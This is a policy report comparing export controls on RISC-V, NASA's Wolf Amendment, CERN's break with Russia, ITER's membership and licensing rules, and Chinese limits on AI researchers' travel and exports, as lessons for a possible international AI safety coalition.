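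Members of Congress urged the Commerce Secretary in November 2023 to stop American know-how from helping China use RISC-V to get around chip controls, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023). Evertiq reported that the committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese companies on RISC-V. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that controls on standards work were probably the only regulatory tool with a chance of slowing China's use of RISC-V, and that the move to Switzerland severely limited Washington's options.

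The American engineer bunnie, who works with RISC-V, argued in *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V* that restrictions would only reduce American participation and strengthen Arm, the dominant supplier of competing designs. This is persuasive for the existing instruction set, which China already has. Restrictions could still deprive Chinese companies of future American improvements, but only by keeping Americans out of the shared project.

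The pressure continued after the 2024 exemption. In September 2025, Senator Mark Warner wrote to the bureau that Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker Phytium, both on the Entity List, held nearly half the seats on RISC-V's board. Warner (2025) accepted that Chinese participation in open groups might be unavoidable but objected to Chinese companies governing them. He asked the bureau to consider using its "deemed export" powers, which treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, where listed companies have a governing role. He also wrote that the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used AI software, had accepted leading Chinese companies. The 2024 exemption depends on what people share and for what purpose, so a rule based on who sits on the board would partly reverse it.

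### What a safety coalition could copy

Publication is the easiest feature for a safety coalition to copy, because a coalition that wants other developers to adopt its test methods or incident-report format will have to publish them anyway. It could still charge for membership. When one standards body told the bureau that it gave its standards only to dues-paying members, the bureau replied that this could count as publication if any interested member of the public could pay and join. A coalition that admitted developers by invitation could not rely on that answer, but it could post its finished standards online.

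Confidential incident reports are harder to bring under the exemption. In comments on the 2022 rule, one organisation complained that the restrictions deprived it of time-sensitive information about cyberattacks and software flaws. Another warned that listed companies might not share the flaws they discovered if they were shut out. The bureau acknowledged the problem, but its 2024 definition still covers only work connected with a standard. The exemption would allow members to write a standard for reporting AI incidents, but a confidential report with no connection to a standard would need another legal basis if it contained controlled technology.

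A new coalition cannot easily copy Huawei's bargaining position. Huawei already belonged to hundreds of standards bodies, many of which would have continued without the Americans, so American companies could show the government that its restrictions were hurting them. If American AI developers founded a coalition without Chinese members, they would not lose any existing influence. They would have more to lose in an international body where Chinese developers were already helping to write AI standards. When the bureau widened the exemption in 2022, it asked companies whether the new version was broad enough to preserve American leadership in AI.

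## NASA's limits on work with China and CERN's break with Russia

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station, and since 2011 an American law has kept NASA from working with it bilaterally. In 2024 CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, ended formal cooperation with Russia that had begun in 1967. CERN had to find other people and money for work that Russian institutes had promised, whereas NASA had no Chinese modules or staff on the station to replace.

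### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment is a clause in the annual law that funds NASA. Its author, Frank Wolf, was a Virginia congressman who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget. The version in the Congressional Record (2026) for 8 January bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically authorises it. It also bars them from paying to host official Chinese visitors at NASA's facilities.

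An activity can go ahead without a new law if NASA consults the FBI and then certifies two things:

1. There is no risk that China or a Chinese-owned company will obtain technology or information that matters to national or economic security.
2. It will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human-rights violations.

NASA must send the certification to the FBI and to the appropriations committees of both houses of Congress at least 30 days in advance, with the agenda, main participants, place and time. Even an official who considers the risk small cannot honestly certify that there is "no risk". Wolf has described the FBI as the certifying body, but under the law's text, NASA makes the decision.

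Because the restriction covers only work done "bilaterally," NASA can join projects and conferences in which China is one of several participants. NASA treats a paper written only by American and Chinese institutions as bilateral, but some projects with a third country on the author list may also be effectively bilateral.

NASA passes the ban on to universities through its grants. Applicants must promise that nobody on the project will work bilaterally with China, even if no money changes hands. A law firm's analysis, *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (Ropes & Gray, 2026), points out that NASA's guidance has counted Chinese universities as "China" since February 2021, although the law's wording does not directly support this.

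### How NASA has applied the ban

NASA reports fewer than 50 certifications in about 15 years, for conferences, meetings and limited work in science and aeronautics. The figure comes from *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, an investigation the House Select Committee on China published in May 2026. The committee also searched a decade of scientific papers and found hundreds that acknowledged NASA's support and appeared to involve bilateral work with Chinese institutions, some of which do defence research. It concluded that NASA had monitored its grants poorly and that universities had not enforced the rules.

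The papers are weaker evidence of violations than their number suggests. The initial search returned more than 2,000, including some that had only used NASA's public data. Ropes & Gray adds that a researcher may do all the work in the United States, take a job in China before publication, and list both employers. A scientist who works half-time on a NASA grant may also have an unrelated, separately funded Chinese project. The committee treats co-authorship as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

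Universities still have reason to be careful. In December 2024 the University of Delaware settled civil allegations that it had caused NASA to break the ban by not disclosing a professor's Chinese government affiliations. False promises in grant applications can also lead to triple damages and exclusion from federal funding.

In September 2025 NASA went further than the clause requires by restricting Chinese nationals' access to its buildings, materials and computer network, even if they held valid American visas. AFP's *NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs* (2025) reports that Chinese citizens could previously contribute to research as contractors or students, but not as staff. According to AIP's *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025), those affected lost access to computer systems and meetings from 5 September. Unlike the clause, the new limits apply to individuals because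 of their citizenship.

The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend the ban to all federally funded science. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the rule was due to take effect in December 2026 and did not need Congress's approval. The Post analysed 50,000 of the nearly half a million public comments and found about 88 percent negative.

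### Access to China's lunar samples

The ban can also keep American scientists from material that only China has. China's Chang'e-5 mission brought rock and soil back from the Moon in 2020, including volcanic rock much younger than the Apollo samples. In late 2023 NASA used the certification procedure to let researchers it funds apply for some of this material. In April 2025 China's space agency agreed to lend samples to Brown and Stony Brook universities and to institutions in five other countries.

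In this case the useful knowledge was going to the United States, so the risk of leakage was low and the exception worked. But the certification came roughly three years after the landing and covered only the Chang'e-5 samples. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) reports that a later Chinese mission collected the first samples from the Moon's far side, and that no other country has done the same. NASA-funded scientists would need a separate certification to borrow those samples.

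The select committee argues that China tightly controls access to its own programme while benefiting from Western openness, and that its civilian and military space work are closely integrated. These are reasonable objections to sharing spacecraft technology but poor reasons to restrict the study of borrowed rocks, which is presumably why NASA could certify that study.

### Did exclusion lead China to build its own space station?

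The chronology does not support the common account that China built its own space station because the United States shut it out of the International Space Station. Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) gives this account and dates the exclusion to the Wolf Amendment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | China's leaders approve a three-stage programme of human spaceflight, ending with a space station |
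| 1998 | The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and European countries sign the agreement for the International Space Station, and its first module reaches orbit |
| 2007 | A Chinese vice-minister says that China would like to take part in the international station |
| September 2010 | China approves the construction of its own station |
| April 2011 | The Wolf Amendment becomes law |
| September 2011 | China launches Tiangong-1, a small laboratory for practising docking |
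| April 2021 | China launches the core module of its permanent station, Tiangong |

China had planned a space station for almost two decades before the ban and approved construction seven months before it. Tiangong-1 launched five months after the ban became law, far too soon to have been a response to it.

The amendment did not cause China's exclusion from the International Space Station either. A new partner would have needed the consent of the existing ones, and the United States already opposed Chinese membership in 2010, when the head of the European Space Agency was willing to propose it. But the ban made a later change of policy harder, because NASA could hardly have prepared for a Chinese crew or module without dealing directly with Chinese officials.

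A weaker claim, that exclusion strengthened China's case for self-reliance, is more plausible. China's interest in joining the international station in 2007 suggests that it saw membership as an addition to its own programme, not a substitute. Membership might have led China to build a smaller station, build it later, or design it around foreign equipment. There is no way to tell how much difference exclusion made, since national prestige and military interest also favoured an independent programme.

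China had to pay for a complete station, Tiangong, and learn to run it without the American-led partnership's experience, but it now controls the station alone. NASA's limits could hurt the United States more when the International Space Station retires, around 2030. If no commercial replacement is ready, Tiangong could be the only permanently crewed station in orbit, and NASA would need a certification or a new law to arrange experiments there directly with China.

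### CERN's break with Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's governing Council, which represents the laboratory's member states, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022. In June 2022 it announced that it intended to let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. It confirmed this in December 2023. The agreements were to end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia (CERN, 2023).

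The Council gave the invasion as its reason. It was condemning a government rather than protecting a secret or a commercial lead, so its decision fits none of the usual motives for restricting membership. It based the restriction on affiliation, which meant Russian citizens could stay if they worked for an institute elsewhere. This makes CERN's rule much narrower for individuals than NASA's 2025 limits.

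About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, which has its own agreement with CERN. In September 2024, CERN expected the break to affect about 500 people, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024). Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* put the number at about 350 when CERN's agreement with Russia expired. The counts probably differ in part because people were leaving or changing employers. About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States that let them stay.

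Many of those who had to leave had been based at CERN for years and lost their visas along with their positions. Some had signed statements against the Russian government, which made it dangerous to go home. About 100 doctoral students kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs ($2.7 million) a year for running the experiments, as well as 50 million francs' worth of equipment and other work that Russia had promised for upgrades to the accelerator and detectors. These are modest sums for a laboratory with an annual budget of more than a billion francs. Expertise was harder to replace, because Russian institutes had helped design, build and operate detectors. CERN's research director, Joachim Mnich, thought colleagues had taken over the necessary knowledge in most cases, but accepted that there might be "exceptions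 where science will suffer".

CERN had almost two and a half years to arrange this between the first announcement and the final date. A sudden expulsion in March 2022 would have left CERN far less time to train replacements and given the scientists less time to find other jobs.

CERN has not extended the policy to China. *欧洲核子研究中心与中国机构签约，机制性对话重启*, a China News Service story (孙, 2026), reports that CERN recently renewed a memorandum with an alliance of 25 Chinese universities and institutes. Its members work on all four main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator, and supply detector and accelerator components. American physicists work on the same experiments, which a ban on bilateral projects does not prevent.

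### The vote on Dubna

The Dubna institute is an intergovernmental organisation with 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, and has worked with CERN since 1957. In June 2024 the CERN Council decided not to terminate CERN's agreement with the institute, as Gianotti, CERN's director-general, explained to staff in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* (2024). The measures the Council adopted against the institute in March 2022 stayed in force. Existing work could continue, but only with scientists already involved, and the two sides could not start new projects.

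CERN's spokesman justified the exception by citing the institute's international membership, Swissinfo reports. Other supporters valued the remaining contact, including Hannes Jung, a German physicist who helped found a group promoting science as a force for peace. Critics thought the wider break contradicted CERN's history of working across borders. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist originally from Dubna, worried that without CERN, young Russian students might turn to China or use their skills for military work.

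Opponents denied that Dubna was meaningfully international. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of CERN's experiments, cited public records showing that Russia provided nearly 80 percent of Dubna's budget and 93 percent of its employees. She also said Dubna worked with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for helping to supply the military. Ukraine's delegate to the Council, Borys Grynyov, called the link "a backdoor" for Russian spies, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024).

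Hryn'ova's figures strongly counter the argument from membership because they show that Russia dominates the institute, whatever its legal form. They are less useful for judging the risk of espionage. CERN publishes its results, so a spy would mainly gain unpublished engineering know-how, and ties to military suppliers do not show that any of it reached those suppliers. The limits on new people and projects reduce that risk but do not eliminate it.

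The vote depended on a distinction that other programmes would not have drawn. The CHIPS rules, for example, treat any organisation with its principal place of business in Russia as a foreign entity of concern, however many countries belong to it. Russia also kept its place in the ITER fusion project despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026).

### Ways back

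The Wolf Amendment would lapse if Congress left it out of one year's spending law, but Congress has renewed it under both Republican and Democratic majorities. A bill introduced in July 2025 would put the ban in a separate law and extend it to the National Space Council, according to congress.wiki (2025). NASA can make exceptions through certifications, but only for one activity at a time, which is a weak basis for a long project.

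CERN's members tried to make their break reversible. Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry* reports that Gianotti spoke of "leaving the door ajar" after the June 2022 decision. A return would require a new agreement, and others would have taken over the Russian institutes' tasks. CERN plans to run its upgraded collider from 2030 to 2041, and the components are already in mass production. If Russia came back in the 2030s, its scientists could still analyse data, but they would have missed most of the construction.

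Dubna's scientists could make a return easier because they still know the experiments and the people who run them. But the institute cannot send newcomers, so that group will shrink as members retire or change jobs.

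## ITER: a project that kept rival states as members

ITER, a nuclear fusion experiment under construction in southern France, kept Russia as a full member after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, while CERN was preparing to end its cooperation with Russia. The other members are the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. American and Chinese officials sit on the same governing council, and their countries pay equal shares of the construction cost.

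Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas heated to more than 100 million degrees. The target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for at least 400 seconds, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The machine will not generate electricity, but its members are funding it to find out whether a power station could work on the same principle.

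### From the 1985 summit to the 2006 agreement

The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow assembled the first tokamak in 1954, according to ITER (2026). The Soviets therefore had expertise to offer when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed joint fusion research at their Geneva summit in November 1985. ITER describes that summit as the decisive political push behind the project.

The Soviet Union (later Russia), the United States, Japan and the Europeans designed ITER together. By the late 1990s the design had become very expensive. Congress stopped paying for it, and the United States left in 1999. The other three finished designing a reactor that would cost about half as much before the United States rejoined in 2003.

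China and South Korea also joined in 2003, and India followed in 2005. In Xinhua's *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026), Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general, recalls that China started from very small laboratories with little technology or know-how. ITER therefore probably admitted China more for its money than for its expertise. SEMATECH had opened to foreign chipmakers for a similar reason, when larger wafers became too expensive for its American members alone.

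The members chose the French site at Cadarache in June 2005 and signed the agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. It came into force on 24 October 2007, according to the University of Oslo's record of the treaty.

### Paying in components

The EU pays the most because it is the host. Evroux (2026), in *Nuclear fusion*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives these shares:

| Member | Construction | Operation |
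|---|---|---|
| EU | 45.5% | 34% |
| Japan, United States | 9.1% each | 13% each |
| China, India, Russia, South Korea | 9.1% each | 10% each |

Members contribute mostly in kind rather than in cash. Article 8 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows them to provide finished components, other goods and services, or seconded staff. Each member has a "domestic agency" that supplies its share, usually by placing orders with its own industry. Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, told Vesti, a Russian state news site, in July 2026 that investment by Russian companies and research teams made up 90 percent of the country's contribution.

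In-kind payment makes membership easier to defend at home, since much of the money goes to domestic firms, which also learn to make the parts. But it makes the total cost hard to establish, because members get credit for the value they agreed in advance for each component, whatever they actually spend.

### Votes and access to results

Under Article 6, the ITER Council must be unanimous to admit a new member, change the cost shares, set the total budget or appoint the director-general. On most other questions, members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted to reflect their contributions.

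Because admitting a new member requires unanimity, any member can veto a newcomer. Britain used to take part in ITER through Euratom, the EU's nuclear research body, which it has decided not to rejoin. Science|Business reports that any workaround to keep Britain partly involved would need the consent of the founding members, including Russia.

Article 10 of the ITER agreement requires the organization to publish its scientific results after allowing a reasonable time to protect inventions. The agreement's annex on intellectual property gives members further rights, which depend on where the knowledge came from.

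| Knowledge | For publicly funded fusion research | For commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|
| New inventions made by a member while working on ITER | Free, irrevocable licence for all members (4.1.2) | Licence on terms at least as good as the inventor gives anyone else (4.1.3) |
| Earlier inventions built into a component | Free licence, if ITER needs them to build, run or repair the machine (4.2.2) | Owner must make its "best efforts" to license them or supply the component (4.2.5) |
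| Earlier trade secrets built into a component | Free for ITER's own use on the machine (4.2.3); for other members, best efforts to license them or sell the part (4.2.4) | Best efforts (4.2.5) |

A Chinese company that works on ITER can obtain a licence for an American invention made for the project and use it to build a commercial reactor in China. But it has no firm right to the manufacturing secrets an American supplier had before the project. This arrangement protects companies' existing advantages while stopping any member from keeping new inventions to itself.

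Article 20 of the ITER agreement allows only peaceful uses of technology that members generate or receive under the agreement, and forbids them to pass it on for weapons. It provides for no inspections and requires members only to consult each other about problems. It also leaves national export controls in force, so the United States can withhold a controlled item from the project without breaking the treaty. The Wolf Amendment does not block American work on ITER, because the Energy Department manages that work, not NASA.

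### Leaving, and not being made to leave

No member could withdraw during the first ten years. Since October 2017, Article 26 has let any member except the host give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year. The departing member must still pay its full share of construction costs and, if it leaves once ITER is operating, its share of the cost of dismantling the machine. It keeps its licences, and those it has granted to others remain in force.

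A member that leaves during construction therefore saves very little and loses access to the experiment. But the other members have no strong way to collect what it owes. Article 25 of the ITER Agreement provides for consultation and mediation, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. The United States exposed this weakness when Congress cut the country's planned 2008 contribution from $160 million to about $10 million, and the country remained a member.

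No article of the ITER Agreement allows the members to expel anyone. Adding one would require every member to ratify the amendment, including the one the others wanted to remove. The EU, which has had the strongest reasons to break with Russia, is also the only member that cannot withdraw, because the agreement bans the host from leaving.

### One component: the vacuum vessel

The vacuum vessel is the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reactions. Its nine wedge-shaped sectors, which weigh 440 tonnes each, have to fit together in a ring. World Nuclear News reports that South Korea was originally going to make two and Europe seven, but that South Korea took over two of Europe's in 2016.

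Before a sector of the vessel goes into the reactor pit, assembly crews attach two large magnets and a set of thermal shields. European and Japanese manufacturers made the magnets, Russia contributed to the superconducting cable inside them, and India supplied shielding for the vessel's walls. Russia was also responsible for the upper ports, the openings at the top of the vessel.

If South Korea had given notice in 2018, its membership would have ended in 2019, before any sector had reached France. Korea would still have owed four sectors, but if it had refused to deliver them, the ring could not have been completed and the other members' parts would have sat in storage. Europe would have been the obvious replacement because it was already making the other five sectors. But it had just handed two of the missing four over to Korea, and it would have had no secure claim to Korean manufacturers'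 trade secrets. The project would probably have survived, but with a delay of several years and at Europe's expense.

If Korea left now, it would do less damage than before. Every large part for the core of the machine has arrived, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). The other members would mainly have to cover Korea's tenth of the operating costs. If they divided it in proportion to their own shares, the EU's share would rise from 34 to about 38 percent. The members therefore depended on each other most while the parts were still being made. Once the last parts arrive, members will stay mainly because they want to use the reactor.

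### Russia after 2022

Science|Business described a "deafening silence" from ITER in the weeks after the invasion, while other research projects were cutting Russia off. All seven members took part in the Council meeting that November, one of them by video, according to ITER's *Addressing challenges*.

Russia had not yet delivered its largest component, a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across that weighed about 160 tonnes. It was one of six that circle the reactor. Europe was responsible for the other five and had ordered one from a Chinese institute. The Russian magnet was due to leave St Petersburg in May 2022, but sanctions against Russian ships docking in Europe delayed it. It left on 1 November and reached Cadarache on 10 February 2023 (ITER, 2023). The delay did little harm because the magnet belongs at the top of the machine and the assembly crews did not need it yet. If it had never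 arrived, Europe could presumably have made another, but that would have taken years.

Anatoly Krasilnikov, who heads the Russian agency for ITER, presented the shipment as proof that Russian industry was still developing despite foreign pressure, according to Nuclear Engineering International. His agency is part of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation.

The EU has also banned Russian funding of European scientific bodies, as Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports. Financial sanctions affect ITER less than shipping restrictions do, because a member that contributes mostly equipment, such as magnets and switchgear, makes few bank transfers.

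In May 2025, three members of the European Parliament asked how the European Commission planned to end Russia's participation in ITER. According to Leave Russia, a site that tracks organisations' ties to the country, they pointed out that the Commission's plan to stop relying on Russian nuclear energy did not mention fusion. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a state could leave ITER only by its own choice.

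This is a fair reading of the agreement, but general treaty law also allows the other parties, acting together, to suspend a state that seriously breaches the treaty itself. However, Russia had kept making its deliveries, and China and India would have had to agree to a suspension. CERN could end its cooperation with Russia more easily because its agreements were about to expire, whereas ITER's runs until 2042.

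Relations have since become closer. In June 2026 ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, visited St Petersburg and signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute on joint research and training young scientists. The institute also gave him an honorary doctorate. Its president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, said in December that Russians would take several management posts at Cadarache, according to Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026). ITER has not announced these appointments, but Article 7 calls for a distribution of posts that takes account of members' contributions.

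Critics object to what Russia gains from membership. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), which summarises an article by a Ukrainian energy analyst, calls the situation at ITER alarming. RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, a commentary from a British defence institute, describes Rosatom as an important supplier of conventional military technology for the war. ITER has also strengthened Rosatom's industrial base. To make parts for the reactor, Russia built a plant in Glazov that can produce 30 tonnes of superconductors a year. Sputnik reports that a domestic superconductor industry was the country's greatest gain from the project.

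This shows a limit of the peaceful-use clause, which restricts technology from the project but cannot stop a member from using the income and experience to strengthen a company that also makes weapons. None of this is evidence that ITER's superconductors have helped the Russian army.

### Delay and rising costs

When the members signed the agreement, they expected ITER to start operating in 2016 and to cost about €5 billion to build, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

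| Plan | Start of operation | Construction cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | €5 billion |
| Original construction schedule | First plasma (hot gas in the machine) in 2018 | |
| 2016 revision | First plasma in 2025 | |
| 2024 revision | First fusion, with deuterium fuel, in 2035; full deuterium-tritium fuel by 2039 | €18–22 billion |

The slip from 2025 to 2035 somewhat overstates the delay, because under the 2024 plan, known as Baseline 2024, ITER will begin with a more complete machine instead of an early demonstration. ITER's *Support for baseline approach* (2024) reports that the Council endorsed the plan's overall approach that November.

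ITER has not revised the schedule since, and assembly is going well. In November 2025 the Council found the project somewhat ahead of schedule and spending less than planned (ITER, 2025). Europe delivered its last vacuum vessel sector in October 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). By late November crews had installed seven of the nine sectors and expected to install the last two by mid-2027.

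Some of the earlier delay came from how members divided the work. Europe and Korea each had to equip factories and train welders to make vessel sectors, and Europe and Japan did the same for the magnets attached to them. A single buyer would probably have chosen one manufacturer for each component. But members joined partly to acquire these skills, so duplication that looks wasteful to an engineer was part of what the governments were paying for.

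Dividing the work also created many places where one country's component had to fit another's. The edges of the first vessel sectors to arrive deviated too far from the design to be welded as planned. Cooling pipes on the thermal shields cracked, and in 2023 crews had to lift out a module they had already installed. Inspenet, a trade publication, reports that repairs to the sectors and thermal shields were still on the Council's agenda in 2024. Split manufacture probably made these problems harder to manage, because ITER's director-general cannot simply replace a contractor that works for a member's domestic agency. It did not directly cause them, since those first sectors all came from Korea and any supplier can make a faulty pipe.

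The delay also conflicts with the agreement's expiry date. Article 24 sets a term of 35 years, ending in October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the reactor down unless France accepts a shorter period. Experiments would then have to stop in 2037, two years before ITER is due to use its full fuel mix. The members can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but they must decide unanimously by October 2036. Russia, China and the United States will therefore each be able to block ITER's most important experiments by vetoing an extension.

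### How far AI safety resembles fusion

ITER's members signed their agreement when fusion power was decades from the market and no government wanted to pay for such a machine alone. They gave up little by promising each other commercial licences, because nobody yet had a product to protect.

Evroux reports that private investment in fusion had reached €8.6 billion by 2025, with 53 percent in the United States and 34 percent in China. Jørgensen told ITER's staff in September 2026 that he wanted the EU to be the first to commercialise fusion, according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*. The ITER agreement has survived this competition, but members now put much of their effort into work outside ITER. The United States spent €681 million on its main fusion programme in 2025, and only about €143 million of that went to ITER. Bécoulet now ranks China among the world leaders in fusion,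 and credits heavy investment and training as well as international cooperation.

AI developers would be negotiating while already selling competing products. Most are also companies, which cannot sign a treaty or promise that their governments will issue export licences. ITER's founders took 21 years to get from the Geneva summit to a signed agreement, which is far too long for a field where a model can be out of date within months.

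ITER and a coalition of AI developers differ most in what holds their members together. A member that leaves ITER can't run its share of the reactor alone, but a developer that leaves a coalition can copy its methods for testing AI models and go on using them. A coalition that shared only finished research would therefore give its members little reason to stay. Sharing incident reports would create a stronger tie, because a developer that left would miss the new ones. A jointly owned testing centre, with each member supplying computers or staff, would come closest to ITER's arrangement, but it would also carry more of the security risks that Bucknall and colleagues associate with shared infrastructure.

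ITER has no expulsion clause, which kept Russian and Western engineers working together through a war. The same arrangement would suit a group that exchanges warnings about dangerous incidents, because its members most need contact when relations are bad. A group whose members promise to limit risky development has more need of a way to remove one that cheats. ITER can check whether a magnet has arrived, but a broken promise about an unreleased AI model may stay hidden for months.

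Article 20's treatment of export controls would be easier to copy. It has allowed the United States and China to belong to the same project for two decades while each keeps the right to decide what technology it sends abroad. An AI coalition could include the same clause, provided that its members could do useful work with the technology that was still shared.

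## Chinese state restrictions on AI firms' and researchers' foreign collaboration

Since 2025, China has been extending its export controls, along with limits on travel and investment, to AI. If a coalition invited a Chinese developer with Washington's consent, the developer might still need Beijing's permission to send a researcher or hand over a model. ITER's members likewise kept their own export controls when they promised to work together.

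### Travel approval for AI staff

In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, because it feared data leaks, theft of technology and recruitment by foreign companies. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* describes both this advice and a stricter rule, which Bloomberg first reported on 26 May 2026. People working on strategically important AI projects, including at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, reportedly now need official approval before leaving China. Under an earlier directive, some AI engineers had to report foreign trips but could still make them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*.

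China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, senior university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, but extending these limits to private firms was unusual. Bloomberg's sources said officials chose people for their importance to China's AI ambitions, not just for their employer or rank, so a junior researcher could be restricted when a senior manager was not.

In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel abroad, even for short trips. Two people told Bloomberg that government agencies had informed several specialists of the requirement and that officials planned to add more names over time (InternetUA, 2026). The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) writes that the measure is not a complete travel ban.

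All information about who is on the list comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. When the approval rule came to light in May, Tom's Hardware found no official guidance on which jobs it covered. The legal power to stop people from leaving China is better established. 吳 reports that new State Council rules, in force since 15 September 2026, let officials block the departure of anyone who might endanger the country's industrial or technological security. But the existence of this general power does not confirm that officials are using it on Alibaba or DeepSeek staff.

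If the reports are right, a Chinese developer could still send someone to a coalition's annual meeting, provided it applied in time and officials agreed. It could also ask the other members to meet in China. The approval rule would do more harm to a coalition organised like SEMATECH, which planned to draw most of its staff from member companies on two-year assignments. Officials who fear losing an engineer to a foreign employer have much more reason to refuse a two-year assignment abroad than a two-day trip.

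### Meta's attempt to buy Manus

Bloomberg linked the travel rules to official alarm over Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out multi-step tasks for users. Its developers built the agent in China, and it attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

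Several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, according to 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine. In April 2026, the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase of Manus and told the parties to cancel it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

This decision was public, unlike the travel list. Officials looked past the company's registration in Singapore, as American ownership tests also do, but the objection 荣 describes had little to do with ownership. Manus had developed its technology in China and then packaged it for sale through what the article calls a Singapore shell company. A research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai called this "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that Manus had tried to wash off its Chinese origins.

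The Manus case is weak evidence that Beijing would forbid joint safety research, because Meta wanted to own Manus, whereas a company that joins a safety coalition keeps its staff and technology. The case is more relevant to a coalition that asks members to put people and patents into a jointly owned centre abroad. Chinese officials might well see such a centre as another way of moving a company's best assets out of the country.

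### The export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The July 2025 version, which CSET translated as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, added several methods for making lithium-ion batteries. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

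The notice from 商务部 (2026), China's commerce ministry, allowed a month for comments. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the new list must first register the transfer. This applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign party take control of the company that owns it. The rule on foreign control would have covered the sale of Manus if its technology was still in China and on the list.

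Under the draft, 荣 explains, the core technology of a large AI model needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its developer used at least $10^{26}$ computing operations to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training.
3. It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but is in the top ten. However, its weights are public, and the draft exempts technology already in the public domain. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but it is a closed model, so that exemption does not cover it.

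The commerce ministry's spokesman told Xinhua how officials would treat different kinds of exports. The table shows how those answers would apply to what a coalition might want from a Chinese member.

| What foreign members would receive | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Use of a model through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other software) | Not an export |
| Weights and papers that are already public | Not covered |
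| A controlled model that its developer is about to publish | Automatic licence or similar |
| Technology for joint research that uses foreign resources | Automatic licence or similar |
| Technology for work on international standards | Automatic licence or similar |
| A closed, controlled model to run on their own servers | Licence |
| AI methods for finding flaws in software | Licence |
| AI methods for generating and altering malicious code | Banned |

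Foreign testers could therefore query even a controlled Chinese model over the internet, which is enough to find out whether it gives dangerous answers. Interpretability researchers also need the weights. For a closed model, the developer would have to get a licence or perhaps bring the researchers to China. The ministry's test is whether controlled technology moves from China to a foreign country, so an inspection on the developer's own computers in Beijing might not count as an export. But officials might count the knowledge the inspectors take home.

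Tests of hacking ability would be the hardest to share. The commerce ministry fears that non-state groups could use AI-generated malicious code against power networks, defence systems or government computers. Test questions are less sensitive than a working attack tool, but a careful company would want official advice before sending either.

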